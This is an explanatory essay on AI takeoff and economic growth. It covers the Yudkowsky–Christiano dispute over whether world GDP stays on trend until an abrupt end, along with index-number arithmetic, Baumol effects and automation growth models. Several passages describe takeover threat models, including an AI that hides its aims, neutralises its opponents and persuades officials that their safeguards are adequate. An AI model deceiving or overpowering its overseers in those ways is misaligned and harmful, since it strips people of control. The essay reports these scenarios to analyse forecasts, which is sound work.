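# Would world output stay on trend until an abrupt end under advanced AI? The economic arguments and the evidence

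## The claim, the rival forecasts and the arithmetic of growth

World output, also called gross world product or world GDP (gross domestic product), is the value of all the final goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for price changes. In recent decades it has grown by roughly 3 to 4% a year. People who study advanced AI disagree about what will happen to that rate as AI approaches and then passes human ability at nearly all kinds of work. Some expect growth to speed up visibly for years beforehand. Many economists expect the slow-moving parts of the economy to hold growth near its usual pace. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and an early advocate of the view that AI could kill everyone, expects growth to continue as usual until it suddenly ends.

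The answer affects how people should prepare. Years of visible acceleration would warn governments and give researchers slightly weaker systems to test. If no such years come, researchers will have to finish their safety work in advance and without trial and error. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* draws this contrast.

### The 2021 sentence

Yudkowsky made his forecast in September 2021, in comments on *Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. (AI researchers use "takeoff" to mean AI's passage from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one.) In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of those comments and the conversation that followed, he wrote, "I expect world GDP to stay on trend up until the world ends abruptly". His two reasons were that world GDP "wants to stay on a track" and that an AGI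 that builds a nanosystem "can go off that track without being pushed back onto it". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a single system able to do nearly all the work humans do, including research. A nanosystem is molecular-scale machinery, which Yudkowsky imagines such a system designing and using for its own ends.

The first reason is that world GDP is "the sum of more little things than almost anything else", as he put it a week later in Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, another transcript from the same series of discussions. He added that production runs through many stages, and that a leap in one stage does not improve the others. His usual example is vaccines. Researchers could already design one in about a day but then had to wait years for permission to sell it, so an AI system that designs one in an hour would add almost nothing to output. Economists call the slow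 stage a bottleneck, meaning that the other stages need it and its slow improvement limits the total.

The second reason is that Yudkowsky's general system no longer needs the other stages. A firm with a brilliant product still depends on suppliers, staff, customers and a licence, which slow it toward the pace of the rest of the economy. His system can make its own machinery and can evade or overpower the people who would refuse the licence, so nothing in the economy slows it down. In the second transcript he concluded that AI will do little to world GDP until it can bypass the economy altogether.

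These two reasons need separate evidence. Someone can accept the argument about bottlenecks and still doubt that any AI system will escape them. Data on slow approvals and slow adoption support the "on trend" half of the sentence but leave open what a general system could do. Yudkowsky's prediction of an abrupt end also doesn't depend on output staying on trend. He conceded that his model "does not forbid" a year of 10% growth from AI first. He also wrote that everyone would still die in a scenario where persuasive language models talk voters into open borders and new housing, doubling world output in four years.

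### Two rival forecasts

Christiano expects growth to accelerate visibly first. He argues that before anyone builds an extremely powerful system, someone will have built a somewhat weaker one that is already worth a great deal. The economist Robin Hanson argued the gradualist side against Yudkowsky in 2008, and Christiano has since become its main defender. In the 2021 conversation, he called it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year "before doom". But he told Yudkowsky that the basic danger from AI systems with the wrong goals has almost nothing to do with takeoff speed. Astral Codex Ten reports that he puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

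A third forecast comes from economists who stress bottlenecks. They expect growth to stay near trend or rise modestly, with no abrupt end. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, a written debate on AI and growth, includes a moderate version. The economist Matt Clancy thinks growth will very likely pick up as AI spreads through the economy. He puts the chance of explosive growth at only 10 to 20%, mostly at the low end of the explosive range, while his opponent puts it at 65%. These odds don't cover whether people keep control of AI, so a forecast of this kind can leave out an abrupt end without any argument against one.

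Until the final day, Yudkowsky and the economists of the third group predict nearly the same statistics, for overlapping reasons. They disagree about whether an AI system could ever stop depending on the slow stages. The economists expect even very capable systems to keep needing power plants, permits, laboratory time and customers, while Yudkowsky expects one system to find a way around all of them. A year of 3% growth is about equally likely on either view, so it doesn't favor one over the other. It is weak evidence against Christiano's view, and will be stronger evidence if AI systems become much more capable while output growth stays the same.

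Astral Codex Ten joked that Christiano's world and Yudkowsky's "look the same until you are dead". The joke fits Yudkowsky's and the economists' forecasts better, because Christiano predicts a stage of faster growth that people would live to see. Christiano and Yudkowsky still had trouble framing a bet to test their forecasts. They agreed that a year of 10% growth clearly due to AI would favour Christiano, provided it was not just a rebound from a pandemic slump. But Christiano pointed out that Yudkowsky could not win such a bet before the end of the world.

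### Real output, growth rates and doubling times

Nominal GDP is the total value of a year's final goods and services at that year's prices. It can rise because people made more or because prices went up. Real GDP removes the effect of price changes. For example, an economy that sells 100 loaves at $2 and 10 haircuts at $20 has a nominal GDP of $400. If it sells 110 loaves at $2.20 and 10 haircuts at $22 the next year, nominal GDP grows by 15.5% to $462. At the first year's prices, the second year's goods and services are worth $420, so real GDP has grown by 5%. The rest of the increase comes from a 10% rise in prices.

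Here both prices rose at the same rate. When the price of one good collapses while others hold steady, measured growth depends on which year's prices serve as weights. A good that takes a small part of people's spending may also improve enormously without changing the total much. Calculating world output also requires converting national totals into a common currency, and the choice of conversion can shift the world growth rate by a fraction of a percentage point. All three forecasts concern real output.

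Growth compounds because each year's increase applies to a base that earlier increases have enlarged. At a steady yearly rate g, written as a decimal, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. At 3%, doubling takes about 23 years, compared with 33 if each year added only 3% of the starting level.

| Growth per year | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| 3% | about 23 years |
| 4% | about 18 years |
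| 9% | 8 years |
| 10% | about 7.3 years |
| 19% | 4 years |
| 30% | about 2.6 years |
| 41% | 2 years |
| 100% | 1 year |

The participants use slightly different figures for the trend growth rate. Yudkowsky wrote 5%, from memory. Christiano looked it up during the conversation and found 3 to 4% a year since 2010, and 5.5% in 2006–2007. Astral Codex Ten says world output doubles about every 25 years, or 2.8% a year. These differences don't affect the argument much, because even 5% is far below the 19% a year needed to double output in four years. At 3.5% a year, output grows by about 15% in four years.

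"Explosive growth" often means growth above 30% a year, although the threshold varies. Clancy used a lower rate, 20%, to illustrate the idea. He noted that output per person grew roughly 2% a year over the twentieth century, so a decade at 20% would bring about ninety years of progress. He compared the change to going from covered wagons to rockets.

### The doubling test

Much of the later discussion uses a criterion from Christiano's 2018 essay. He predicted that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and that an eight-year doubling will come before the first two-year doubling. He calls a future that meets this criterion a slow takeoff and one that fails it a fast takeoff. Fast takeoffs are rare in the historical record by that standard. For the research group AI Impacts, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo checked historical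 estimates and found only two apparent cases of output doubling without first having doubled over an interval four times as long, neither later than 3000 BC.

The word "complete" means that the four-year doubling has to finish before the one-year doubling begins. Without this requirement, any growing economy that doubled in one year would pass the test, because output would also at least double over a four-year stretch that included that year. Suppose that growth in successive years runs at 4, 8, 15, 20, 25, 30, 60 and then 100%. This path passes, because the four years from 15 to 30% multiply output by about 2.2 before the final year begins. A path of 4, 4, 4, 10, 30 and then 100% fails, because output rises by only 55% in the four years before the last one.

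People on that second path would still see a year of 10% growth and a year of 30% growth before the final jump. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense can therefore include much visible acceleration. Yudkowsky's main forecast is an extreme case of fast takeoff, with no unusual year before the jump.

The test works poorly for steady growth. If output grows at 3% for the next two centuries, it will not double within four years or within one, so Christiano's prediction will have failed, though nobody would call that world a fast takeoff. The test is useful for sorting futures in which output doubles within a year at some point, and the economists of the third group mostly expect no such year.

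The labels can also cause confusion about dates, because a takeoff of either speed could begin tomorrow or a century from now. Christiano wrote that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky objected that this is true only when counting back from the arrival of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and that the arrival date differs between the two views. He said that, counting forward from 2021, people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects later than he does.

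In Yudkowsky's main forecast, growth stays at about 5% a year "and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". Output in the ordinary sense consists of things that people buy at prices they pay, so it would end when the people died, even if machines kept building things. This forecast is easily confused with the fast-takeoff view as Christiano described it, in which growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky rejected that as an account of his view, and his main forecast includes no period of 3,000% growth. At that rate, output would double every ten or eleven weeks and end the year 31 times as large.

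If consuming and transforming the solar system over a few days may count as the first one-year doubling of world output, however, Yudkowsky was happy to argue that no four-year doubling will come before it. He called that conclusion "massively overdetermined", meaning that several separate reasons would each be enough to establish it. Astral Codex Ten allows for the same broad reading, in which someone finds a way to put a dollar value on what AI systems make for their own purposes after humanity is gone. Counted that way, Yudkowsky's future contains a one-year doubling and is a clear case of fast takeoff, but in ordinary national accounts output never doubles faster than the trend before the series stops.

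### Capability, output and control

This debate mixes three questions: how fast AI systems gain ability, how fast world output grows, and whether people can still prevent an AI takeover. Christiano's test measures output growth. He chose it as an indicator of the other two because he assumed that abilities great enough to transform the world would show up in production. Yudkowsky doubts that link, and told Christiano that caring about GDP at all "still feels pretty alien to me".

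Other writers measure AI's abilities directly. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* estimates the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy and AI that could automate all of them. Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, it gives about a 25% chance that this takes under a year, 50% under three years and 80% under ten. This differs from measuring output, because firms may leave a task to people long after AI could readily do it. If the interval instead runs from 20% to 100% of the tasks in AI research and development alone, the chance that it lasts under three years falls from 50% to 30%. The author expects AI research to be automated earlier than the wider economy, so AI would already be speeding up its own development by the time it could do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks.

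People often use an argument about one quantity to draw conclusions about another. A reader pointed out an example in response to *Heretical thoughts on AI*, a post in which the economist Eli Dourado doubts that AI will do much for growth. If Dourado is right, the reader wrote, a gradual rise in AI ability should have less economic effect, but that is no reason to expect ability to rise suddenly.

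Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that the date that matters is the point of no return, after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. That point may come before an AI takeover, and it may come years before output accelerates, at the same time, or years after. In one of his scenarios, AI improves gradually and publicly, with profitable products and widespread alarm, but new technology takes several years to spread widely enough to affect world output. A system that hides its real aims needs less time than that to neutralise its opponents, so people lose control while output is still growing at about 3% a year. Growth then jumps to 300%, with no intermediate period at 30%.

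In his other, opposite scenario, a government takes over the country's largest computing centres and builds a human-level system so large that each hour of its thinking costs $10,000. The system is too expensive to transform the economy, but it is clever enough to neutralise its opposition, partly by persuading officials that their safeguards are adequate. Shortages of computing power and the remaining restrictions then hold growth back, so world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year. By Christiano's test, this counts as a slow takeoff, although people lost control before growth began to accelerate.

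## How real GDP absorbs sudden change in single goods

Yudkowsky's remark that world GDP is a sum of many little things matches how statisticians calculate real growth: they weight each good by how much people spend on it. This supports the "on trend" half of his forecast as long as AI transforms a few goods at a time. The support weakens as AI reaches more of the economy, a point that people who cite the smoothness of GDP in this debate often overlook.

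### Growth as a weighted average

Take an economy that makes n goods, in quantities x₁ to xₙ, at prices p₁ to pₙ. Total spending is Y = Σ pᵢxᵢ. With prices held still, real output changes over a short period by Σ pᵢΔxᵢ. Dividing by Y, and multiplying and dividing each term by xᵢ, gives

growth = Σ (pᵢxᵢ / Y) × (Δxᵢ / xᵢ) = Σ sᵢgᵢ

Here sᵢ is a good's share of total spending and gᵢ is the growth rate of its quantity. Total growth is the average of these growth rates, weighted by spending share. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, the economist Philip Trammell (2026) gives the example of a good with 20% of spending, which adds 0.2 percentage points to growth when its quantity rises by 1%.

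Over longer periods prices and shares change, so statisticians have to choose which ones to use. They once valued every year's goods at the prices of a single base year. Nearly all rich countries now use chain-weighting, in which statisticians calculate growth from each year to the next with up-to-date weights, then multiply the yearly results together. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) switched in 1996 because computer prices had fallen so far that its growth figures depended heavily on the choice of base year.

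### Hulten's theorem

Firms also buy goods from each other, and many of AI's early uses are in that kind of work. In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten published a theorem that covers it. If an industry learns to make more from the same inputs, total output rises by the industry's productivity gain times its sales as a fraction of GDP:

growth = Σ (salesᵢ / GDP) × (productivity growthᵢ)

An industry with sales worth 5% of GDP that becomes 10% more productive therefore adds about 0.5% to output. This holds whether the industry generates electricity, which every other industry uses, or serves restaurant meals. The weights add up to more than one because sales include what firms sell to each other. Economists who estimate AI's effect on output often start from this theorem.

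The theorem holds for small changes in an efficient economy, where the price of each good equals both the cost of making one more unit and the value of that unit to its buyer. Monopolies, taxes and legal limits prevent this. For instance, a law that caps the number of new homes lifts their price above the cost of building them, so builders' sales overstate what better building methods would add to output.

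The restriction to small changes matters more for AI. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) extended the theorem to large changes. Their effect also depends on the links between industries and on the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily one good can replace another. This elasticity matters because a large change alters the spending shares.

Suppose a good accounts for 2% of spending, the cost of making it falls to a tenth, and nothing else changes. If people keep spending 2% of their money on it (an elasticity of 1), real output rises by 4.7%. If the good easily replaces others (an elasticity of 2), people shift their spending towards it and output rises by 18%. If it replaces others poorly (an elasticity of 0.5), output rises by 2.8%, and even making the good free would raise output by only 4.1%.

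### One jump, four growth rates

The choice of prices can affect measured real growth as much as the advance itself. Suppose people spend $100 in the first year, buying 2 units of one good and 98 units of everything else, all at $1 each. The next year, the good's price falls to 10 cents and they buy 20 units, so they still spend $2 on it. They also buy 2% more of everything else, or 99.96 units, still at $1 each. Four standard methods each give a different figure for real growth.

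- **Old prices.** The second year's goods are worth 20 + 99.96 = $119.96 at the first year's prices. Growth is 20%.
- **New prices.** At the second year's prices, the first year's goods are worth 0.20 + 98 = $98.20 and the second year's are worth 2 + 99.96 = $101.96. Growth is 3.8%.
- **The Fisher index.** This is the geometric mean of the first two answers, √(1.1996 × 1.0383) = 1.116. Growth is 11.6%. The BEA chains an index of this kind.
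- **Continuous tracking.** If the price falls smoothly and statisticians update the shares at every moment, the good's share stays at about 2%. The logarithm of growth is 0.02 × ln 10 + 0.98 × ln 1.02 = 0.0655, so growth is 6.8%.

The answers differ because they value the 18 extra units at different prices. At old prices the units are worth $18, but buyers would not have bought all of them at $1 each. At new prices they are worth $1.80, but buyers would have paid more than 10 cents for the first few. Continuous tracking values each unit at the price at which someone first buys it, for a total of about $4.60.

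If the same advance is spread over ten years, the good's quantity grows by 26% a year and its price falls by 21% a year, while everything else still grows by 2% a year.

| Method | Growth if the jump takes one year | Growth in the first of ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Old prices | 20.0% | 2.48% |
| New prices | 3.8% | 2.38% |
| Fisher index | 11.6% | 2.43% |
| Continuous tracking | 6.8% | 2.43% |

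The methods now agree that the advance adds less than half a percentage point a year to growth. That is smaller than the gap between the 3% and 4% that people quote for trend growth in world output. But if the whole advance reached buyers within a year, American statisticians would report growth of nearly 12%. A small spending share therefore keeps growth on trend only if buyers also take up the new good slowly.

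Chain-weighting matters even when the change is gradual. If statisticians kept using the first year's prices, the good would make up a growing share of the total, and measured growth would rise from 2.5% to 4.9% by the tenth year. With chained weights, growth stays at about 2.4%.

### Does GDP track only what technology leaves alone?

In *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth drew a much stronger conclusion about AI from the choice of prices. He was puzzled that real GDP in the United States had grown only about sixfold since 1960, even though his desk held a laptop, a smartphone and an internet connection. He estimated that the equivalent of any one of them would have cost at least a hundred times an average yearly income in 1960, if anyone could have made it at all.

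His explanation is that statisticians calculate real GDP at recent prices. He illustrates this with an economy that makes 3 units of apples and 3 units of brass, at $1 a unit. A new technique then cuts the price of brass to 10 cents, and people buy 15 units of it, while the price and quantity of apples stay the same. At the old prices, output triples from $6 to $18. At the new prices, it rises by only 36%, from $3.30 to $4.50. He guesses that the cost of a transistor has fallen by a factor of a trillion since 1960, so all the transistors of 1960 would be worth almost nothing at today's prices.

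Wentworth concludes that real GDP mainly tracks the goods that technology has transformed least. He had treated the long, smooth record of GDP growth as fairly strong evidence against a sudden jump in AI, but came to think it was almost no evidence, because real GDP would look smooth even after a huge jump. Statisticians would use prices from after the jump, and something, such as old master paintings, would surely remain as scarce as before. One reader who reviewed the essay uses it to answer people who are sure that AI would raise GDP drastically before killing everyone.

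Commenters replied that official statistics don't work this way. Wentworth had already noted that the American series in his essay uses chain-weighting, but he thought the lesson was much the same over long periods. With chained figures, he wrote, rapid growth in one sector raises GDP growth for a few years, until falling prices reduce the sector's weight. This concession matters a lot for the question of AI, because Christiano predicts a few years of faster growth before any catastrophe and Yudkowsky doubts there will be any such period.

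The brass example also shows less smoothing than Wentworth suggests. Apple production did not grow, yet total output grew by 36% even at the new prices, about ten times the usual rate for world output. By the Fisher index, it grew by 102%. Growth at the new prices is small only if the price of brass falls by a much larger factor than its quantity rises. If brass fell to a thousandth of its old price and people still bought 15 units, growth would be 0.4% at the new prices but still 74% by the Fisher index.

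Another commenter argued that falling weights are often correct. The commenter's example was wine from 2058, which no amount of money can buy today and which will be cheap in 2058, though nobody would call 2058 a strange world for that reason. By the same argument, the transistors of 1960 planned flights to the Moon and ran banks, while an extra transistor today may only sharpen a video, so its low price reflects how little one more unit adds. If people keep finding valuable uses for a good as it gets cheaper, they spend more on it and its weight rises.

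Wentworth answered that a price measures the value of the last unit, and that the first few smartphones were worth far more to their buyers than the latest few. He also said his point was about prediction, since a GDP curve can look almost the same with or without a revolution in electronics. This is true of electronics when other sectors make up most of GDP. Wentworth would use output valued at old prices to judge how strange the future will look, but that measure can also mislead. Trammell imagines someone turning the oceans into orange juice. Output at last year's prices would soar, but the economy would be ordinary apart from the free orange juice.

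Smooth GDP growth in the past does not show that individual technologies improved smoothly, so it is poor evidence that AI's abilities will. But whether GDP would stay smooth after a huge jump in AI's abilities depends on how much of the economy AI changes. Wentworth suggests this when he discusses stagnation. He thinks GDP growth was faster when nearly every major industry was improving quickly, and slower in recent decades, when most of the rapid progress came from information technology. By that reasoning, an AI system that improved nearly every industry should raise measured growth.

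### New goods and falling growth

Trammell, who works at the research institute Epoch AI, has a different argument for why growth might look ordinary during enormous technological change, based on how people's spending changes as they get richer. The argument applies to chain-weighted figures and would hold even if statisticians had perfect data.

Economists call preferences homothetic when, at given prices, people divide their money among goods in the same proportions however rich they are. When everyone shares the same homothetic preferences, real consumption rises and falls exactly with an index of how well off people are, and the order in which goods improve makes no difference. But real preferences aren't homothetic. As Trammell points out, Elon Musk spends a smaller share of his budget on basic calories than a starving person does.

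In his main example, an economy at first makes only food, the quantity of which grows by 5% a year. Then somebody invents string quartets, whose quantity grows by 1% a year once they are established. Each good can give a person only so much satisfaction a day, so as food piles up, people value extra food less and less. They value extra quartets more, because quartets remain scarce. Spending moves from food to quartets until quartets take nearly all of it, and real GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1%. When each good takes half of spending, growth is 3%.

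People in this example have as much food as they would have had without the invention of quartets, and they have music too, yet their real GDP ends up lower. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) shows the same result when workers have to divide their time between the two goods. Real GDP can end up higher by any amount in the world without quartets, although people there are worse off.

The example also shows that real GDP depends on the path an economy takes. Suppose people later lose their quartets and have only the food they would have had anyway. Their real GDP is then lower than if quartets had never existed, because growth slowed while they had quartets and losing them counted as a further fall. A change of fashion can have the opposite effect. If a good doubles in quantity while it takes 10% of spending, then halves after its share has dropped to 1%, every quantity is back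 where it began, but chained real GDP is roughly 6% higher.

Slow-growing new goods could be common. If a fixed number of researchers work on more and more goods, each good improves more slowly. Firms also make new products in small numbers at first, which slows progress wherever they learn by producing. But Trammell admits that many recent inventions, such as semiconductors, have grown faster than old goods such as musical performances. New goods like these would raise measured growth.

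His most extreme model has an endless line of goods, each of which becomes free at its own date. At any moment people have unlimited amounts of the goods that are already free, and they spend all their money on those due to become free within the next unit of time. A good that will become free after a fraction i of that unit has a weight of −4i ln i in total spending, and its quantity grows at a rate of −1/(i ln i). As a good nears becoming free, its growth speeds up and its weight shrinks in proportion, so the product of the two is always 4. Total growth therefore stays constant at 400% per unit of time, which is 4% a year if the unit is a century.

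Trammell compares this to books. Anyone can open as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, but readers spend their money on new books. He tentatively suggests that a similar process helps to explain why growth has been so steady in the richest countries. As evidence, he cites James Bessen's finding that several important kinds of goods took a rising share of GDP as they became plentiful, then a falling share. Horii's *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (2025) also tries to explain stable growth through the arrival of a constant number of new goods per unit of time. Horii objects that standard theories require spillovers between producers to have one exact strength, and that detailed data do not support this requirement.

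Growth is constant in the model of free goods because goods become free at a steady pace. If AI made them become free ten times as fast, growth in the model would be ten times as high. So the model shows how every good in turn can become unlimited while total growth stays the same, but it doesn't imply that growth would hold steady if AI sped up all of technology. New goods would keep a general speed-up from showing in GDP growth only if AI also moved spending towards goods whose production grows slowly.

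Trammell claims this is possible but doesn't consider it the most likely outcome. He thinks enormous measured growth is the natural central case if robots can make everything, including more robots. Overall, he sees about a 50% chance that growth will never exceed ten times its current rate, or roughly 30% a year. Two-thirds of that probability comes from the possibility that goods in fixed supply, such as natural beaches, will hold growth down permanently. The other third, about a one-in-six chance overall, covers everything else that could keep growth that low, including new goods.

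### When the smoothing fails

A sudden advance in technology is hardest to see in total output when the affected goods have small spending shares, demand for them saturates, buyers adopt them gradually, and output in many other industries moves independently. An AI system that designs vaccines or writes advertisements can meet all four of these conditions. A system that can do nearly all human work would fail to meet at least two.

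The assumption that most clearly fails is that the changing goods make up a small share of spending. Suppose that goods with 60% of spending become ten times as plentiful at a tenth of the price within a year, while the rest stay the same. Growth is 540% at old prices, 117% at new prices and 273% by the Fisher index, so output more than doubles even by the method that gives the lowest figure. If AI doubled the quantity of every good, all the methods would give exactly 100%, because the weights would no longer matter.

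Under advanced AI, growth rates in different industries would also not be independent. In an economy of 100 equal-sized industries, each industry's growth might typically vary by 10 percentage points from year to year. If the industries vary independently, their good and bad years mostly cancel out, and total growth varies by about 1 point. If a single cause moves them all together, total growth varies by the full 10 points. Past inventions mostly reached different industries at different times, but a single general AI system could improve many of them at once, and its next version could do so again.

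Saturated demand would still hold down growth in real GDP, but less than one might expect. In the same example, suppose people want only twice as much of the goods whose prices have fallen by 90%. Growth is then 60% at old prices, 13% at new prices and 34% by the Fisher index, before counting whatever the freed workers and machines make instead. Saturation in today's goods also gives firms a reason to make new ones, and a general AI system could help produce those too.

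Gradual adoption is the condition most likely to hold, because permits, construction and other bottlenecks could slow even a very capable system while people remain in charge. But if the tenfold increase in 60% of the economy were spread over ten years, output would still grow about 15% a year and double in five years. Adoption would have to take about 140 years to keep the added growth to one percentage point a year.

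These figures are based on the assumption that output of the affected goods grows tenfold. Economists who expect bottlenecks to hold growth near its trend can accept the arithmetic but reject that assumption.

### The economy and the statistics

Output figures can stay smooth because an advance adds little to what people can buy, or because the figures miss what it adds. In the first case, the smoothing happens in the economy itself, so even perfect statistics would show it. Suppose AI cuts prices by a factor of ten for goods that make up half the cost of a $100 basket. The basket now costs $55. If AI cuts those prices by a factor of ten thousand instead, the basket costs just over $50. The second advance is a thousand times as large but saves only about $5 more, because buyers still pay full price for the other half.

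In the second case, an advance matters a great deal to people but its value never enters the accounts. One commenter on Wentworth's essay imagined a pill that gives everybody thirty more years of health. If it starts out expensive and gets cheaper over time, its sales raise GDP a lot. If someone supplies it to everyone for almost nothing, its sales add little, and spending on other healthcare may collapse, so measured output could even fall.

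In *GDP as a Measure of Economic Well-being*, Dynan and Sheiner (2018) find that the main weaknesses of official GDP figures lie in how they account for changes in individual goods. Statisticians adjust reasonably well for price changes when a good's quality stays the same, but they may miss much of the benefit of new or improving goods. Free internet services are also hard to measure. Still, much of the research they review finds that measurement error explains at most a small part of the weak growth since the early 2000s, although a few economists think it matters more. It is therefore unlikely that official figures missed a large acceleration in output, at least up to 2018.

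Well-being could have changed more than standard measures show. Trammell and Jones estimated the change from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. Their main calculation suggests that lifetime well-being in the United States may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, while standard methods based on consumption suggest that it roughly doubled. But the estimate is very sensitive to the interest rate. If the correct rate is four percentage points above the rate on short-term government debt, the same method shows well-being falling by more than half.

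Other data can help show why measured output stays smooth. If AI systems keep improving while output, energy use and employment all stay near their trends, the slow parts of the economy are probably holding back AI's effects. If energy use or employment changes sharply while measured output does not, the output figures are probably missing part of the change. Trammell recommends tracking several measures for this reason, with energy use as the guide to how fast people use up physical resources.

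The last stage of Yudkowsky's forecast does not depend on either kind of smoothing, because what machines make for their own use has no share of spending. Most countries also publish GDP only quarterly, so a takeover that lasted a few days would start and finish between two releases, however large its effects.

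## What growth models say about partial and complete automation

Economists who expect AI to leave growth near its trend mostly argue from models in which slow-improving tasks limit how much faster-improving ones can raise output. In models of the same kind, growth can reach 20%, 140% or more a year once machines can do every task. So the forecasts differ mainly because people make different assumptions about how much work will still need humans, and for how long.

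### Two groups of tasks that need each other

Suppose an economy has two groups of tasks and AI can speed up only the first. Let A and B be the amounts of work in each group, and let a be the first group's weight. Economists often write output as

Y = [a·A^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a)·B^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input, A, can replace another, B. At σ = 0.5, a 10% fall in the relative price of A raises the ratio of A to B by about 5%. Plenty of A can make up for a lack of B if σ is above one, but if σ is below one, the economy needs both, and output can never exceed a fixed multiple of the scarcer input.

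At σ = 0.5 the equation simplifies to 1/Y = a/A + (1 − a)/B. If A, B and Y all start at 1 and AI then makes the first group's work free and unlimited, the term a/A falls to zero and Y rises to 1/(1 − a). Output therefore doubles if half of all tasks become free, and rises by a quarter if a fifth do. Further AI progress on the same tasks adds nothing, because their term is already zero.

Spread over ten years, the doubling adds about 7 percentage points a year to growth, and the smaller gain adds about 2. With trend growth of 3%, making half of all work free would therefore barely produce the year of 10% growth that Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed betting on. After the ten years, growth would return to its old rate.

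This calculation leaves out the people and equipment that used to do the free tasks. In the task model of automation reviewed in *Automation* (Restrepo, 2023), machines that take over tasks cut costs but also displace workers. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) moves all the freed inputs to the remaining tasks. If f is the share of tasks that AI has not made free, output then rises by a factor of (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)) instead of (1/f)^(σ/(1−σ)). When half of all tasks become free at σ = 0.5, output quadruples, which is equivalent to growth of 15% a year for a decade. The real gain would probably fall between the two results, since retraining takes time.

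| Share of tasks that become free | σ = 0.5, inputs stay put | σ = 0.5, inputs move | σ = 0.3, inputs stay put | σ = 0.3, inputs move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25× | 1.6× | 1.1× | 1.4× |
| 50% | 2× | 4× | 1.3× | 2.7× |
| 90% | 10× | 100× | 2.7× | 27× |
| 99% | 100× | 10,000× | 7.2× | 720× |

In every column, raising automation from 90% to 99% multiplies output by as much as raising it from zero to 90%. The largest figures assume unlimited machine work, but Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers, far too few to make most work free.

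The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use the version in which inputs stay put to show how little partial automation might raise GDP. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by less than 1% at σ = 0.3 and by 2% at σ = 0.5. They count cognitive work as a third of GDP. Making all of it free would raise GDP by a little under a fifth at σ = 0.3 and by half at σ = 0.5, and would more than triple it at σ = 0.75.

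The choice of elasticity therefore matters a lot, and the evidence for it is indirect. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for substitution between capital and labour in the United States. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for substitution between tasks. They argue that the estimates for capital and labour are too high to use for tasks, because a firm that switches a task from people to machines substitutes capital for labour without substituting one task for another. This is a good reason to choose a lower number, but it doesn't show how much lower. All of these estimates also come from economies in which people had to find ways around shortages, and a general AI system might find more of them.

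### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet still needs four players, no matter how productive factories become. As manufactured goods get cheaper, a growing share of spending goes to work whose productivity hardly improves. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and call the resulting drag on total growth "Baumol effects".

Suppose again that σ is 0.5 and that two groups of tasks each start with half of spending. Work in the first group grows by 10% a year and work in the second by 1%, so total growth starts at 5.5%. After twenty years, the first group has only 15% of spending and total growth has fallen to 2.4%. After forty years, the first group's share is 3% and total growth is 1.3%.

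Computers seem to fit this pattern. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s. Yet Jones and Tonetti find that information technology's share of American private business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. They take this as evidence of an elasticity below one. It is good evidence about computers as tools that people operate, but weaker evidence about machines that take over the work of those people, who receive most of the economy's income.

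Baumol effects can also explain why growth stayed steady during a century of automation. In a 2019 paper, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treated AI as the latest stage of that process. Automation in their model lets people concentrate on fewer tasks, so each remaining task gets more labour. In Jones and Tonetti's simplest version of this effect, the effective amount of labour is proportional to

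(1/(1 − β))^(1/(1−σ))

where β is the share of tasks that machines do. If machines take over 2% of the remaining human tasks every year and σ is 0.3, effective labour grows by about 2.9% a year, even if nobody gets better at any task. Growth can therefore stay steady while β climbs from a third to 80% and beyond. But as Jones and Tonetti report, the 2019 paper also allowed for explosive growth if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

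Benjamin Jones and Liu found another way that growth could stay steady. Automation raises the share of income that goes to machines, while improvements in existing machines make their work cheaper and lower that share. When the two effects balance, growth stays constant even though automation is far from complete. In a 2025 paper, Jones argued that similar bottlenecks could limit growth even if AI automated research and development.

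### A forecast from weak links

Jones and Tonetti call the essential tasks that improve slowly "weak links". Their full model has a continuous range of tasks, and both people and machines can do each one:

output of a task = machine productivity × machines + worker productivity × workers

Firms give a task to machines once machines can do it more cheaply. At that moment the costs are equal, so the switch itself brings no gain. The gain comes afterwards, because the task now improves as fast as machines do:

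productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − worker improvement)

The baseline includes workers' own improvement and any other gains that affect all tasks. For American private business since 1950, Jones and Tonetti estimate a baseline of at most −0.1% a year. They also estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. With a capital share of 0.35, these figures account for nearly all the recorded productivity growth of 1.2% a year.

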